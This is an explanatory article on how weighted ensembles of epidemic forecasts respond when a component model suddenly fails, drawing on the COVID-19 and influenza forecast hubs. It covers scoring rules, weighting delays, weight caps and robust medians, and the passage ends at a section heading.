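# Safeguards for Weighted Forecast Combinations When a Component Model Suddenly Fails

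## What a weighted forecast combination is and how a component can fail

A forecast combination, or ensemble, merges several forecasts of the same quantity into one, and each model or team that supplies a forecast is a component. For example, a health department with five teams' forecasts of next month's influenza admissions to a region's hospitals can merge them instead of choosing the team it trusts most. Forecasters of energy, retail sales, the economy and the weather also combine forecasts. In the 2024–25 influenza season, about 30 academic and industry teams sent weekly forecasts of hospital admissions to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which merged them into a single published forecast (Frutos, Hines and colleagues, 2026, *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts*).

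A weighted combination gives some components more influence than others, using non-negative weights that add up to 1. To set the weights, the combiner usually scores each component's past forecasts with a loss, which measures how bad a forecast was once the outcome is known, and gives more weight to components with low losses. A combination that uses past performance to weight or select its components is called a trained combination. An untrained combination treats all components equally, as the CDC's published ensemble did. The training window is the period of past forecasts used to set the weights; Frutos and colleagues tried windows of 2, 4 and 6 weeks. The forecast horizon is the time between the day a forecast is made and the day it concerns. A forecast of next month's admissions has a horizon of about four weeks, so nobody can score it until that time has passed.

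### Weighted mean and weighted median

Write $q_m$ for the forecast of component $m$, $w_m$ for its weight and $M$ for the number of components. The weighted mean is

$$q^{\text{mean}} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} w_m q_m .$$

The weighted median is the smallest value at which the components forecasting that value or less hold at least half the total weight:

$$q^{\text{median}} = \inf\Big\{q : \sum_{m=1}^{M} w_m \mathbb{1}(q_m \le q) \ge 0.5\Big\}.$$

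The indicator $\mathbb{1}(\cdot)$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Suppose the five teams send these numbers:

| Team | Forecast admissions | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 0.10 |
| B | 950 | 0.15 |
| C | 1,000 | 0.20 |
| D | 1,100 | 0.20 |
| E | 2,000 | 0.35 |

The weighted mean is about 1,353. Adding the weights in order from the lowest forecast gives running totals of 0.10, 0.25, 0.45 and 0.65. The total passes one half at team D, so the weighted median is 1,100. With equal weights, the mean would be 1,190 and the median 1,000. The median resists a single outlying forecast only while that component holds less than half the weight. If the team forecasting 2,000 held more than half, the weighted median would be 2,000 whatever the other four teams forecast.

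### Quantile forecasts and how to score them

A single number doesn't show how uncertain a forecast is, so many teams forecast quantiles. A 0.9 quantile of 1,300 means a 90 percent chance that admissions are 1,300 or below. In 2024–25, FluSight, the CDC's influenza forecasting programme, asked for 23 quantiles, from the 1st to the 99th percentile, at three horizons and for 53 regions, according to *Data-driven forecasting of Flu, RSV, and COVID-19 related outcomes*. The combiner applies the formulas above separately at each quantile level.

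Such forecasts can also be merged by averaging their probabilities instead of their quantiles, which is called a linear pool. The two methods differ most when one component's forecast is far from the others. Shandross, Howerton and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-model ensembles in infectious disease and public health*, point out that a linear pool preserves the disagreement between models, while a quantile average cancels it out. For example, suppose two equally weighted normal forecasts have the same narrow width, but one is centred on 1,000 and the other on 2,000. The quantile average is an equally narrow forecast centred on 1,500, a value to which neither model gives much probability, whereas the linear pool has one peak at 1,000 and another at 2,000.

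The usual loss for quantile forecasts in epidemiology is the weighted interval score (WIS). *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2020) presents it as a generalisation of absolute error. One way to compute it is to penalise each quantile for its distance from the outcome and average the penalties. At level $\tau$, the penalty per admission is $2\tau$ if the outcome is above the quantile and $2(1-\tau)$ if it is below. Both are 1 for the median, so the WIS of a forecast with only a median is its absolute error.

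Suppose team C forecasts a 0.1 quantile of 800, a median of 1,000 and a 0.9 quantile of 1,300, and 1,500 patients arrive. The penalties for the three quantiles are 0.2 × 700 = 140, 1 × 500 = 500 and 1.8 × 200 = 360, and the score is their average, 333. If 1,100 patients had arrived, the score would have been 67. A more cautious team with the same median but outer quantiles of 600 and 1,600 would have scored 233 in the first case and 100 in the second. Its wider range gives it a higher (worse) score in ordinary weeks and a lower (better) one in a surge.

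Relative WIS is a forecaster's WIS divided by that of a reference forecast, so a value below 1 means the forecaster did better than the reference. Readers have to check the reference because it varies between papers. Frutos and colleagues scored their ensembles against the untrained median, while *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths* (Ray, Brooks and colleagues, 2022) scored components against a baseline that carries the last observed value forward.

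### Why combine, and why equal weights are hard to beat

Combining pays because errors partly cancel. For two unbiased forecasts with error variances $\sigma_1^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$ and correlation $\rho$, the error variance of the combination is

$$w^2\sigma_1^2 + (1-w)^2\sigma_2^2 + 2w(1-w)\rho\sigma_1\sigma_2 .$$

With equal variances and equal weights, this comes to $(1+\rho)/2$ times the variance of either forecast alone. Combining forecasts with uncorrelated errors therefore halves the variance, but a correlation of 0.9 reduces it by only 5 percent. Real components tend to have highly correlated errors because they usually draw on overlapping data and similar methods, as Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022) note in *Forecast combinations*, their review of fifty years of work. Combining also removes the need to choose a single model. This matters more when the process being forecast changes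 abruptly, since a mixture of slow and fast-adapting models is less exposed to the change than any one of them.

In applications, the simple average repeatedly matches or beats combinations with weights estimated from past performance, even though weights that reflect accuracy should do better and never do worse when the error variances are known. The economists James Stock and Mark Watson named this the forecast combination puzzle in 2004. Smith and Wallis (2009), in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, attributed it to errors in estimating the weights from small samples, and Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues worked out the theory in *The forecast combination puzzle*. In the simplest case, with two forecasts and an estimated weight that is independent of them, estimation increases the combination's error variance by the variance of the weight times the variance of the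 difference between the forecasts.

Estimated weights can have little room to improve on a simple average. Suppose two forecasts have uncorrelated errors with variances of 1 and 1.5. The best weight on the better forecast is 0.6, which gives a combined variance of 0.600, against 0.625 for equal weights. Estimating the weight adds 2.5 times the estimate's variance, so the simple average is more accurate if the estimate typically differs from 0.6 by more than 0.1. If the errors are also independent over time and normally distributed, getting that difference below 0.1 takes roughly two dozen scored forecasts, or nearly half a year of weekly data. Pooling data from many regions reduces the time needed, but by less than the number of regions suggests, because their errors are correlated.

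Frazier, Covey and colleagues (2023), in *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, attribute the puzzle partly to the tests used to compare forecast accuracy. In their simulations the best weight was 0.25, yet a standard test rejected equal weights less than half the time at every sample size below 1,000. They also show that the puzzle goes away when the forecaster estimates the models and the weights in a single step. A health agency that receives finished forecasts from outside teams can't do that. *The Simulacrum* (2026) still treats the puzzle as unsolved and proposes estimating the weight with a neural network trained on simulated mixtures.

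The influenza results are consistent with small and unstable gains. Frutos and colleagues found that at least one trained national ensemble beat the untrained median in each of three seasons, but the best ensemble was different each time. The best one in 2024–25, a weighted mean with a two-week window, had a relative WIS of 0.80 that season but 2.32 in 2022–23.

Equal weights are still not safe in general. Qian, Rolling and colleagues (2019) argue in *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* that many published comparisons had already screened out poor candidates, so the simple average was tested only on well-behaved ones. Such screening would miss a component that breaks in the middle of a season.

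### Three kinds of sudden failure

A component fails suddenly when its errors rise sharply within a few forecast periods, relative to its own past errors and usually to those of the other components. Sudden failures can have quite different causes, and the evidence of them appears at different times.

The clearest case is a corrupted forecast, caused by a software error or bad input data. In mid-February 2021, the count of COVID-19 deaths in Ohio had a large spike, which the data provider spread over earlier weeks in the version of the data available seven days later. Ray and colleagues show that the forecasts teams made from the faulty data differed from one another by orders of magnitude. Other corrupted forecasts predicted near-zero cases at the height of a wave.

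A corrupted forecast can often be caught on the day it arrives by comparing it with the latest data and the other components. Nagraj, Benefield and colleagues (2025), in *PLANES*, automated this review with seven checks, including ones that flag a jump larger than any in the location's history, a prediction interval that narrows at longer horizons, and a zero where the data have never contained one. They ran the checks on 29,488 influenza forecasts from 2022–23. About 80 percent drew one flag or none, and forecasts with one flag were about as accurate as those with none. Among forecasts with two or more flags, the median WIS rose with each additional flag, but the correlation between flag count and WIS was only 0.27, so two flags justify a closer look and not much more. The same checks work on the input data, which helps when a forecasting model is sound but its data are wrong. One check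 exists because a state had reported identical hospital figures for more than seven days in a row.

In the second kind of failure, the software runs correctly and the data are sound, but the model's assumptions no longer hold. For example, a trend-following model extends recent growth. If admissions stand at 980 and have been growing by 40 percent a week, it forecasts about 3,765 four weeks out. If the wave peaks and admissions fall back to 900 by then, the forecast is about four times the actual number, though the same model may have been the best available a month earlier. One model in the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected such forecasts for the CDC, went from best to worst within weeks during the Delta wave of 2021. This kind of error is common. In *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024) grouped forecasts by the phase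 of the epidemic they were predicting and found that forecasts of a rise were most frequent for the peak.

Plausibility checks are little help here. A continued trend looks normal, and one of the PLANES checks flags a change of slope, so the model that correctly forecasts the turn is more likely to be flagged. Scores will identify the model that wrongly continued the trend, but only as outcomes come in, which takes one week for its one-week forecast and four weeks for the forecast with the largest error. Other data sometimes give an earlier signal. Falling case counts are an early sign of a fall in deaths, and Ray and colleagues found that trained ensembles often caught turns in deaths. They knew of no comparable leading indicator for cases.

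The third kind is shared failure, in which most or all components err in the same direction. Lopez and colleagues report that during the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves, fewer than half of the outcomes fell inside the 95 percent prediction intervals. Teams generally forecast too low while cases rose and too high while they fell, and the CDC stopped publishing case forecasts in December 2021. A similar failure occurred in Germany and Poland in the autumn of 2020, when restrictions were changing fast and most case models struggled to beat a forecast that repeats the last value, according to *National and subnational short-term forecasting of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*.

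Comparing forecasts with outcomes reveals a failure that all the components share, but comparing the components with one another does not, because they agree. One check is the share of outcomes that fall inside the forecast intervals, and another is how the forecasts score against a simple baseline. Both have to wait for at least the shortest forecast horizon. Changing the weights can't repair a shared failure. A weighted mean or median always lies between the lowest and highest components, so if every component is too low, every weighting is too low.

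A safeguard also has to distinguish a broken model from one that correctly forecasts a surge before the others do. Ray and colleagues observe that at most two forecasters accurately predicted the growth at the start of new COVID-19 waves. They also note that the few correct forecasts of exponential growth in January 2022 closely resembled earlier ones for Florida and Texas that turned out wrong. A rule that removes outliers would have removed both. Similarly, a check against the largest jump on record would flag a correct forecast of a record surge. Nagraj and colleagues do not remove flagged forecasts automatically, because the right response depends on the context and may need a person's review. When they reviewed their own influenza forecasts in 2023–24, they set aside any with two or more flags for a person to decide on.

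Team E's forecast of 2,000 could reflect a software error or a real surge in patients. If it is an error and 1,000 patients arrive, the weighted mean misses by about 350, while a simple average of the other four teams' forecasts misses by about 12. If the surge is real and 2,000 patients arrive, the weighted mean is about 650 too low, and dropping team E raises the shortfall to more than 1,000. The department won't know which case is true for a month, and if it publishes weekly, it will have issued several more forecasts by then.

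## Why a failed component keeps its weight

A trained combination reduces a component's weight only after outcomes have shown its forecasts to be bad, and even then it averages the new bad scores with the earlier good ones. A component that breaks today therefore keeps influencing the combined forecast for weeks, and how many depends on the weighting rule. The best-documented rule is the one the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub used for its trained ensembles, and the CDC has since tried it on influenza.

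### The Forecast Hub's weighting rule

Each week, Ray and colleagues calculated every component's relative WIS over the previous 12 weeks, with the last-value baseline as the reference. They kept the ten best components and gave component $m$ in week $s$ the weight

$$w_s^m = \frac{\exp(-\theta_s\, r_s^m)}{\sum_{m'} \exp(-\theta_s\, r_s^{m'})},$$

where $r_s^m$ is the component's relative WIS. The number $\theta_s$, which is never negative, determines how strongly the weights respond to differences in past accuracy. At zero, all components get the same weight. As it grows, the weight concentrates on the components with the lowest scores. The researchers re-estimated $\theta$ every week by trying a grid of values and keeping the one that would have given the ensemble the lowest WIS over the training window, summed over all locations.

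The researchers used one set of weights for every state and all four weekly horizons. When a component's forecast for a state was missing, they set its weight there to zero and scaled up the other weights to sum to 1. A component can therefore gain weight even if its record has not improved. For example, if the leading component has a weight of 0.5 and its forecasts stop arriving, another component's weight rises from 0.3 to 0.6.

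### How long a broken component keeps its lead

Suppose a combination has three components, A, B and C, and $\theta$ is fixed at 4 to keep the arithmetic simple. Over the past 12 weeks, A has had an average loss of 0.5, while B and C have each averaged 1.0. Since exp(−4 × 0.5) is 0.135 and exp(−4 × 1.0) is 0.018, A's weight is 0.135 / (0.135 + 0.018 + 0.018), or 0.79. A then fails, and every forecast it issues from week 0 onwards has a loss of 3, six times its previous average. B and C continue to average 1.0.

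When the first outcome comes in, A's average loss rises to (11 × 0.5 + 3) / 12, or 0.71. That is still the lowest of the three, so A keeps the largest weight, 0.62. A second scored failure lowers the weight to 0.41, and only the third lowers it below the one-third share it would have under equal weighting.

These weights are computed from losses averaged over many regions, so the error in a single region can be much larger than the average suggests. Suppose that A's forecasts for one region are now 100 too high and those of B and C are 10 too high. The simple average is then 40 too high every week. The table gives the error of the weighted combinations.

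| A's failures scored so far | A's average loss | A's weight | Error of weighted mean | Error of weighted median | Week reached, one-week-ahead forecasts | Week reached, four-week-ahead forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.79 | 81 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 65 | 100 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.41 | 47 | 10 | 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 1.13 | 0.23 | 31 | 10 | 3 | 6 |

With one-week-ahead forecasts, the weighted mean is worse than the simple average for the three forecasts issued in weeks 0 to 2, by a total of 73. With four-week-ahead forecasts, it is worse for six forecasts in a row, by a total of 196, because four forecasts are issued with A at its full weight of 0.79 before the first can be scored. The weighted median equals A's forecast while A holds more than half the weight. After that, A's error no longer affects it.

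The number of failures needed has a simple formula. Let $g$ be A's former advantage over the others (0.5 here), $\Delta$ the jump in its loss (2.5) and $n$ the number of forecasts in the window. A drops below equal weight at the first whole number of scored failures greater than

$$\frac{n\,g}{\Delta} = \frac{12 \times 0.5}{2.5} = 2.4 .$$

If that number is $k$ and the horizon is $h$ weeks, the drop comes in week $k + h - 1$. A better past record lengthens the delay, and a more severe failure shortens it. A larger $\theta$ gives A more weight at the start but doesn't change when A loses its lead. With $\theta$ at 8, for example, A would start with a weight of 0.96 and still fall below one third only at the third failure.

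The example simplifies the Hub's rule in two ways. First, it holds $\theta$ fixed, while the Hub re-estimates it every week. Re-estimating could reduce the damage, since concentrated weights score worse in the training window after a run of bad forecasts from the leading component. But the estimate uses the same 12 weeks, and the component's forecasts were still good in most of them. Second, the example counts every week equally. The WIS is in units of cases or deaths, so in the Hub's averages a week with ten times as many cases counts for roughly ten times as much. A failure at the height of a wave can therefore end a component's lead faster than in the example. A failure in a quiet month just after a wave has little effect until the large numbers have left the window.

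The same averaging also keeps a component's weight low after it has recovered. If A's one-week-ahead forecasts return to normal from week 3, its weight stays at 0.23 until week 13, when the first failure drops out of the window, and gets back to 0.79 only in week 15. In a 2021 article about the Hub's early experiments, published on the International Institute of Forecasters' blog, Ray, Brooks and colleagues pointed out that a generally good component could lose weight over a single bad forecast caused by a coding bug that its team has already fixed.

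### Window length, horizon and late data

In the formula, the number of failures needed rises in proportion to the length of the window. If the combiner uses its full 40-week history instead of 12 weeks, A falls below equal weight at the ninth failure, which comes in week 12 for four-week-ahead forecasts. A four-week window would need only one failure, but it would also demote a sound component after one unlucky week.

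The evidence on window length is less clear-cut than the arithmetic. In the 2021 article, Ray and colleagues compared weights estimated from the last four weeks with those estimated from the full history. The full-history weights were steadier and put more on a few components, with a maximum of 0.667 on one case model and 0.595 on one death model. They also gave the lowest average WIS for both cases and deaths, although the difference for cases was small. In later development work on data up to April 2021, Ray and colleagues found only a slight sign that 8 to 12 weeks was better than 4 weeks or the full history. Slow weights therefore did no obvious harm on average, but most weeks are not turning points.

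Trained weights can make forecasts worse in volatile periods. Frutos and colleagues found that a weighted median with a six-week window beat the untrained median in the 2022–23 and 2023–24 influenza seasons, both nationally and for the states. In 2024–25, a season with several peaks and rapid changes, it did worse than the untrained median at both levels, with a relative WIS of 1.08 nationally and 1.01 for the states. They suggest that longer windows may be slower to shift weight to the models that capture rapid change. The losses are small, but these ensembles limited every component's weight to 0.3, so none could dominate as A does in the example.

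Qian and colleagues isolated the effect of window length in a simulation with abrupt breaks in the data. Two methods that weight forecasts by past accuracy beat the simple average once they used only the most recent 40 or 20 observations. A method that estimates the weights by regression got worse as the window shrank, because using fewer observations reduced precision more than using more recent ones helped.

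The delay also applies to a component that improves. In the spring of 2020, Bowman, Silk and colleagues tested several ways of combining British COVID-19 models (*Uncertainty quantification for epidemiological forecasts of COVID-19 through combinations of model predictions*, 2020). On 1 May one model became the best at forecasting daily deaths in the South East of England. The combination methods began to give it a high weight only with the forecasts of 11 May, after two rounds of new forecasts on 4 and 7 May, because they needed enough data to detect the change. The evidence covers only one model, one region and four delivery dates, but it shows the lag directly in a working system.

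Bowman and colleagues also describe a cause other than window length. Modelling teams kept changing their models' structure and parameters during the outbreak, so a component's record could belong to a version that no longer existed. Methods that fit a regression on the components' forecasts were affected most. When a component with a large coefficient jumped to a new level after an update, the combined forecast jumped too. Equal weights could beat the trained methods when a model changed substantially or when a good new model arrived without a record. The researchers proposed that teams also supply their latest version's predictions for past dates not used to fit it, so that the combiner would have an up-to-date record to score.

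Something similar happens every autumn in influenza forecasting. The set of models changes from year to year, so Frutos and colleagues could not carry records over from one season to the next. They started their trained ensembles only after teams had been submitting forecasts for at least six weeks. Influenza came unusually early in 2022–23, so they could not compare all the trained ensembles before the peak.

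The forecast horizon causes a delay that no choice of window can remove. The Hub's rule partly reduces this delay by sharing weights across horizons, so that errors in one-week-ahead forecasts count against a component early. Their influence depends on the window size. Twelve weekly forecasts with four horizons each make 48 predictions, of which 42 have known outcomes when the combiner sets the weights. If a component starts to fail in week 0, only 6 of those 42 predictions were made after the failure began when weights are set in week 3, and 18 in week 6.

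The early scores are also the least informative about a missed turn, because the longest forecasts have the largest errors. Separate weights for each horizon do not solve the problem. Ray and colleagues tried them and got small gains at one and two weeks but slightly worse scores at three and four. With a four-week window, the weights for four-week-ahead forecasts would be based on a single week of forecasts.

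Theorists of online learning, who study rules that update as outcomes arrive, usually measure the effect of such delays by regret, the amount by which a combination's total loss exceeds that of a comparison forecast, such as the best single component in hindsight. Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013) show in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* that a delay adds to the regret if losses come from a fixed random process, but multiplies it if losses can follow any sequence, including the worst possible one. A component that goes from best to worst without warning is closer to the second case, so long horizons are likely to be especially harmful when components are unstable.

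*Aggregating Strategies for Long-term Forecasting* (2018) discusses a standard solution for forecasts made $D$ steps ahead. The combiner runs $D$ separate weightings in rotation, so that each receives the score for its last forecast before its next turn. This is optimal in theory, but each step uses only $1/D$ of the available scores, so it is far from optimal in practice. For the broken component A and four-week-ahead forecasts, each weighting would update every fourth week, and none would have a score for a third failure before week 12, compared with week 6 under the ordinary rule.

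Late and revised data can delay the response further or send weight to the wrong component. Suppose one component forecasts 1,000 cases and another 750. The first report is 700, so the errors are 300 and 50, and the combiner moves weight to the lower forecast. A few weeks later the health department revises the count to 980, which makes the errors 20 and 230. In the meantime, the weights have favoured the wrong model. Ray and colleagues (2021) warn of the reverse, where a model that always forecasts too high gains undue weight when authorities revise the data upwards. Karami, Redondo Anton and colleagues (2026) tested their method in *Adaptive COVID-19 Trajectory Forecasting Using MAB-Inspired Ensemble Weighting* on final data only, and they acknowledge that revisions would have changed the recent losses and hence the weights.

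Large revisions seem to have been rare, however. When Ray and colleagues removed all forecasts affected by outliers or substantial revisions, they dropped 531 of 19,256 combinations of place, date and horizon, and the ranking of the ensemble methods stayed the same. They did not recompute the weights for this check, so bad data could still have distorted the weights in particular weeks. But the result makes revisions an unlikely explanation for the trained ensembles' main failures.

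### Why trend-following models hold the most weight at a peak

Even a combiner with instant scores and perfect data would often have the wrong weights at a turning point, because models that extend a trend score best while it lasts. Suppose admissions grow by 20 percent a week. A model that extrapolates the growth is exactly right, while one that repeats the last value is 17 percent too low one week ahead and 52 percent too low four weeks ahead. Each further week of growth adds to the extrapolating model's advantage, so its weight is greatest just before the turn. If admissions then level off, the flat forecast is exactly right and the extrapolation is 20 percent too high one week ahead and 107 percent too high four weeks ahead. A shorter scoring window would not help, since the extrapolating model was also the best last week.

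The national peak in COVID-19 cases in early January 2021 followed this pattern. Ray and colleagues report in the 2021 article that trained ensembles forecast cases more accurately than simple ones in November 2020, as cases climbed, but did worse in January, especially at longer horizons. For the forecasts of 11 January, two components together held about 80 percent of the weight in the full-history ensemble, and the weights were the same for every state. In Oklahoma, the article's example, the trained ensemble overshot the peak. The researchers had noticed that the trained ensembles gave most weight to components that tended to continue recent trends, which they call a reasonable strategy most of the time.

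These ensembles set their weights by minimising the ensemble's past WIS, not by the exponential rule, and they still overshot, so the problem doesn't depend on one particular formula. The Hub may have encouraged it by announcing that it would judge forecasters by their average WIS over all weeks, since peaks make up only a small share of them.

In *Evaluation of short-term multi-target respiratory forecasts over winter 2024-25 in England*, Kennedy, Ferguson and colleagues (2026) at the UK Health Security Agency measured how much each model helped at different times in the season. They re-ran all their models for every week, formed every possible combination of three, and compared the average score of the combinations containing a given model with the average of all combinations. For influenza, the cubic regression model, which produces roughly exponential growth or decline, was at its worst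 around the peak in late December and early January. Exponential smoothing and the random walk, whose forecasts are nearly flat, did well then, as did a Gaussian process model whose forecasts drift back towards a constant mean. The evidence covers one influenza peak, and the re-runs used final data and end-of-season settings, but the pattern is what the arithmetic implies.

The best weights also changed over the course of the 2015–16 Zika epidemic in Colombia. In *Trade-offs between individual and ensemble forecasts of an emerging infectious disease*, Oidtman, Omodei and colleagues (2021) compared 16 models that differed in their assumptions, including whether travel between departments spreads the virus. Every four weeks they calculated, in hindsight, which weights would have given the best forecast. Models with travel held most or all of the weight early and late in the epidemic, but models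 without travel held most of it around the peak. The models without travel forecast too low, but their errors were often smaller than those of the models with travel, which forecast too high. A combiner that kept the early weights at the peak would have relied on the models that forecast too high.

### The Delta and Omicron waves

The Hub's researchers tested their trained ensembles under real conditions by fixing the methods on 3 May 2021 and running them unchanged until 14 March 2022, through the Delta and Omicron waves. Before the test, the trained ensembles had beaten their equally weighted counterparts for both cases and deaths.

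For cases, much of that success had coincided with one strong component, LNQ-ens1, which combined three machine learning models using weights its team set by hand each week. In the evaluation by Lopez and colleagues, it was the only forecaster whose 95 percent intervals contained the outcome at least 90 percent of the time at every geographical scale. LNQ-ens1 stopped submitting forecasts in early June 2021, a month into the test, and the trained ensemble then shifted its weight to the Karlen-pypm model.

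Karlen-pypm's record made it a reasonable choice. *On the predictability of COVID-19* (Reich, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2021) reports that the model used current data on circulating variants and predicted upswings in cases fairly accurately, but often forecast far too high near the peak. In July 2021 it was the only forecaster in the Hub to predict the rapid growth at the start of the Delta wave, and its relative WIS was the best by a wide margin. When the wave began to wane, it kept forecasting growth, and within a few weeks its relative WIS was the worst of all. Ray and colleagues describe a similar sequence in the Omicron wave. In January 2022 the JHUAPL-Bucky model was one of the few to forecast the initial rise, but then overshot near the peak.

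Both times, the trained ensembles raised the component's weight just as its performance dropped. A four-week-ahead forecast issued in early July can't be scored until early August, and this delay harmed the ensemble's forecasts twice in each wave. During the rise, when the component was nearly the only one that was right, its good forecasts had not yet raised its weight much. At the peak, its weight reflected its accuracy during the rise, and the scores that would show its new failure were still weeks away.

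In the prospective test, the average WIS for cases was about 2,005 points worse for the weighted mean than for the equally weighted median, and about 2,387 points worse for the weighted median. One point corresponds to one weekly case in a state, so large states and large waves count most. These averages lay far outside the middle half of the differences for individual dates and horizons, so a minority of dates produced most of the loss in accuracy. The three-component example suggests why the weighted median did worse than the weighted mean. While A held most of the weight, the median's error was 100 and the mean's was 81 or less. After seeing how much weight some case models had received, the Hub capped every component's weight at 0.3 from January 2022.

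The trained ensembles did worse than the equally weighted median, which was itself unreliable in this period. Reich and colleagues report that in September 2021 the Hub stopped publishing case forecasts more than one week ahead because the official ensemble, which was that median, had repeatedly failed at longer horizons.

Once the outcomes were known, Ray and colleagues calculated the best possible weights for each week. These hindsight weights were concentrated too. For cases, at least one component had a weight of 0.25 or more on about 95 percent of forecast dates. In both waves, the best weighting would have relied heavily on the model that caught the rise, then shifted to other models as the peak approached. The trained ensembles therefore went wrong in when they relied on that model, not in relying heavily on one component.

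The hindsight weights were only weakly correlated from one week to the next, whereas the trained weights changed slowly, partly because two consecutive 12-week windows share 11 weeks of data. If this week's best weights are a poor guide to next week's, past performance gives a weighting rule little useful information, however quickly the rule reacts. Part of the instability may be noise, because when several components make similar forecasts, many weightings do almost equally well and the best one in a given week can be arbitrary. But the component rankings were also unstable. Over the period, 31 forecasters appeared in the top ten for cases, and many models alternated between the best and worst ranks.

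Choosing between whole methods by their recent results has the same problem. In the 2021 article, Ray and colleagues describe an approach that each week used whichever ensemble method had performed best so far. It would have done worse than keeping the full-history weights throughout, although for deaths it still beat the untrained median on average.

### Why the same rule worked for deaths

For deaths, the same rule with the same 12-week window beat the equally weighted median in nearly every week and was always among the best forecasters in the Hub. The Hub made the weighted median its official method for forecasting deaths in November 2021. Scoring was delayed as long for deaths as for cases, so the difference between the two must come from the components.

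Ray and colleagues attribute the trained ensemble's success with deaths mainly to case counts, which give an early sign of turns in deaths and which the best death models used as an input. A component that handles turns well in one wave is likely to do so in the next, so its record is a useful guide. For cases, many of the best-scoring components were extending the recent trend, so their good scores did not show how they would perform at a peak. Karlen-pypm, like UMass-MechBayes, was one of the consistently good components behind the trained ensemble's success with deaths, but it was also the component behind the Delta failure for cases.

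The Hub's researchers also looked for an early signal for cases, and Reich and colleagues report that digital surveillance data modestly improved case forecasts. The data helped most while cases were stable and often stopped helping when cases rose rapidly, which is when an early signal would be most useful for combining forecasts.

Ray and colleagues examined the forecasts issued the week before each of 159 local peaks in state-level cases and 146 in deaths. For cases, the trained ensembles were better than the untrained median for the peak week itself, when the trend still held, but had much larger errors for the weeks after it. One of these trained ensembles gave equal weight to the ten components with the best past scores, so selection alone was enough to cause a larger overshoot. For deaths, the trained and untrained ensembles did about equally well around peaks.

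Death forecasts were also less exposed to the failure of any one component. The trained ensembles rarely gave a single death model a large weight, and the hindsight weights were spread over more components than for cases. If one of several good models breaks, the others still hold most of the weight while its bad scores accumulate.

The advantage for deaths did not carry over to the European COVID-19 Forecast Hub, where the same methods, applied over the same months, did worse than the equally weighted median for both cases and deaths. About half of the European teams forecast only a few countries, so after the rule picked the ten best components overall, many countries had forecasts from just a few of them, and rescaling gave those few all the weight. Ray and colleagues suggest that using all the components, or estimating weights separately for groups of countries with the same teams, might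 have avoided this, but they did not test either.

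## Weight caps, medians and other limits set in advance

A combiner can't detect a component's failure for weeks, but can limit in advance how much any one component can harm the combined forecast. These limits don't depend on scores or alarms, and they are already in place when the failure happens.

The loosest limits require weights to be non-negative and add up to 1. Without them, estimated weights can magnify a failure. Suppose two unbiased forecasts have error variances of 1 and 4 and an error correlation of 0.8. The weights with the lowest variance are 1.33 on the better forecast and −0.33 on the other, so if the better forecast is 90 too high and the other is accurate, the combination is 120 too high. With both rules in place, the best weights are 1 and 0, and the combination is 90 too high. Zou, Vasnev and colleagues (2025) explain in *A theoretical comparison of weight constraints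 in forecast combination and model averaging* that the rules have the same effect as reducing the estimated covariances before calculating the weights. In this example, the effect is the same as reducing the covariance from 1.6 to 1.0. The rules still allow one component to hold all the weight.

### How far one bad forecast can move a mean and a median

The error of a weighted mean is the weighted sum of the components' errors. If a component with weight $w$ adds $x$ to its forecast, the combination rises by $wx$, however large $x$ is. The weighted median depends on the order and weights of the forecasts, so multiplying the highest forecast by ten doesn't change it. In the table, four components forecast 100, 105, 110 and 115 and share the remaining weight equally.

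| Fifth forecast | Weight on the fifth | Weighted mean | Weighted median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 0.2 | 110 | 110 |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 286 | 110 |
| 10,000 | 0.2 | 2,086 | 110 |
| 1,000 | 0.3 | 375 | 110 |
| 1,000 | 0.6 | 643 | 1,000 |

In the last row, the failing component holds more than half the weight, and the mean is closer to the truth than the median.

A failing component with less than half the total weight still shifts the weighted median somewhat, because its weight counts toward the high or low side. Suppose components with a total weight of $v$ all forecast far too high. The weighted median then falls at the $0.5/(1-v)$ quantile of the sound components' forecasts, which is the 63rd percentile when $v$ is 0.2 and the 83rd when $v$ is 0.4. The damage therefore depends on how much the sound components disagree. If their forecasts lie between 100 and 115, even the 83rd percentile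 is harmless, but if they lie between 100 and 400, it may not be.

Statisticians measure this kind of resistance by the breakdown point, the smallest share of inputs that can move the result arbitrarily far if corrupted. *A Note on Location Parameter Estimation using the Weighted Hodges-Lehmann Estimator* (2023) gives it as 0 for the mean and 0.5 for the median. With a finite number of components $N$, the median's breakdown point is $\lfloor (N+1)/2 \rfloor / N$, so it takes three bad components out of five to move the median arbitrarily far.

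Those values assume equal weights. With unequal weights, robustness depends on the total weight of the bad components, not their number. *Robustness of Generalized Median Computation for Consensus Learning in Arbitrary Spaces* (2025) proves that the weighted median's displacement stays bounded as long as the corrupted items weigh less than the rest. In its counterexample, three numbers have weights of 1, 1 and 3, and corrupting the third can move the median anywhere. Training tends to produce such weights. In *Weighted M-estimators for multivariate clustered data* (2014), the weights that gave the most precise estimates could drastically lower the breakdown point. The Hub's full-history case ensemble had the same weakness when it gave one model a weight of 0.667. Although dozens of teams were contributing, the failure of that one model would have been enough to make the ensemble fail.

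A health department would care about a forecast that is wrong by 20 percent, not only about arbitrarily large errors. *The Threshold Breakdown Point* (2026) uses a more practical definition, the smallest share of inputs that must be replaced to move the estimate by a chosen amount. For the five forecasts in the first row of the table, one corrupted component can move the median by up to 5, two can move it by up to 10, and any larger shift takes three. One corrupted component can move the mean by any amount.

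### Means and medians in epidemic forecasting

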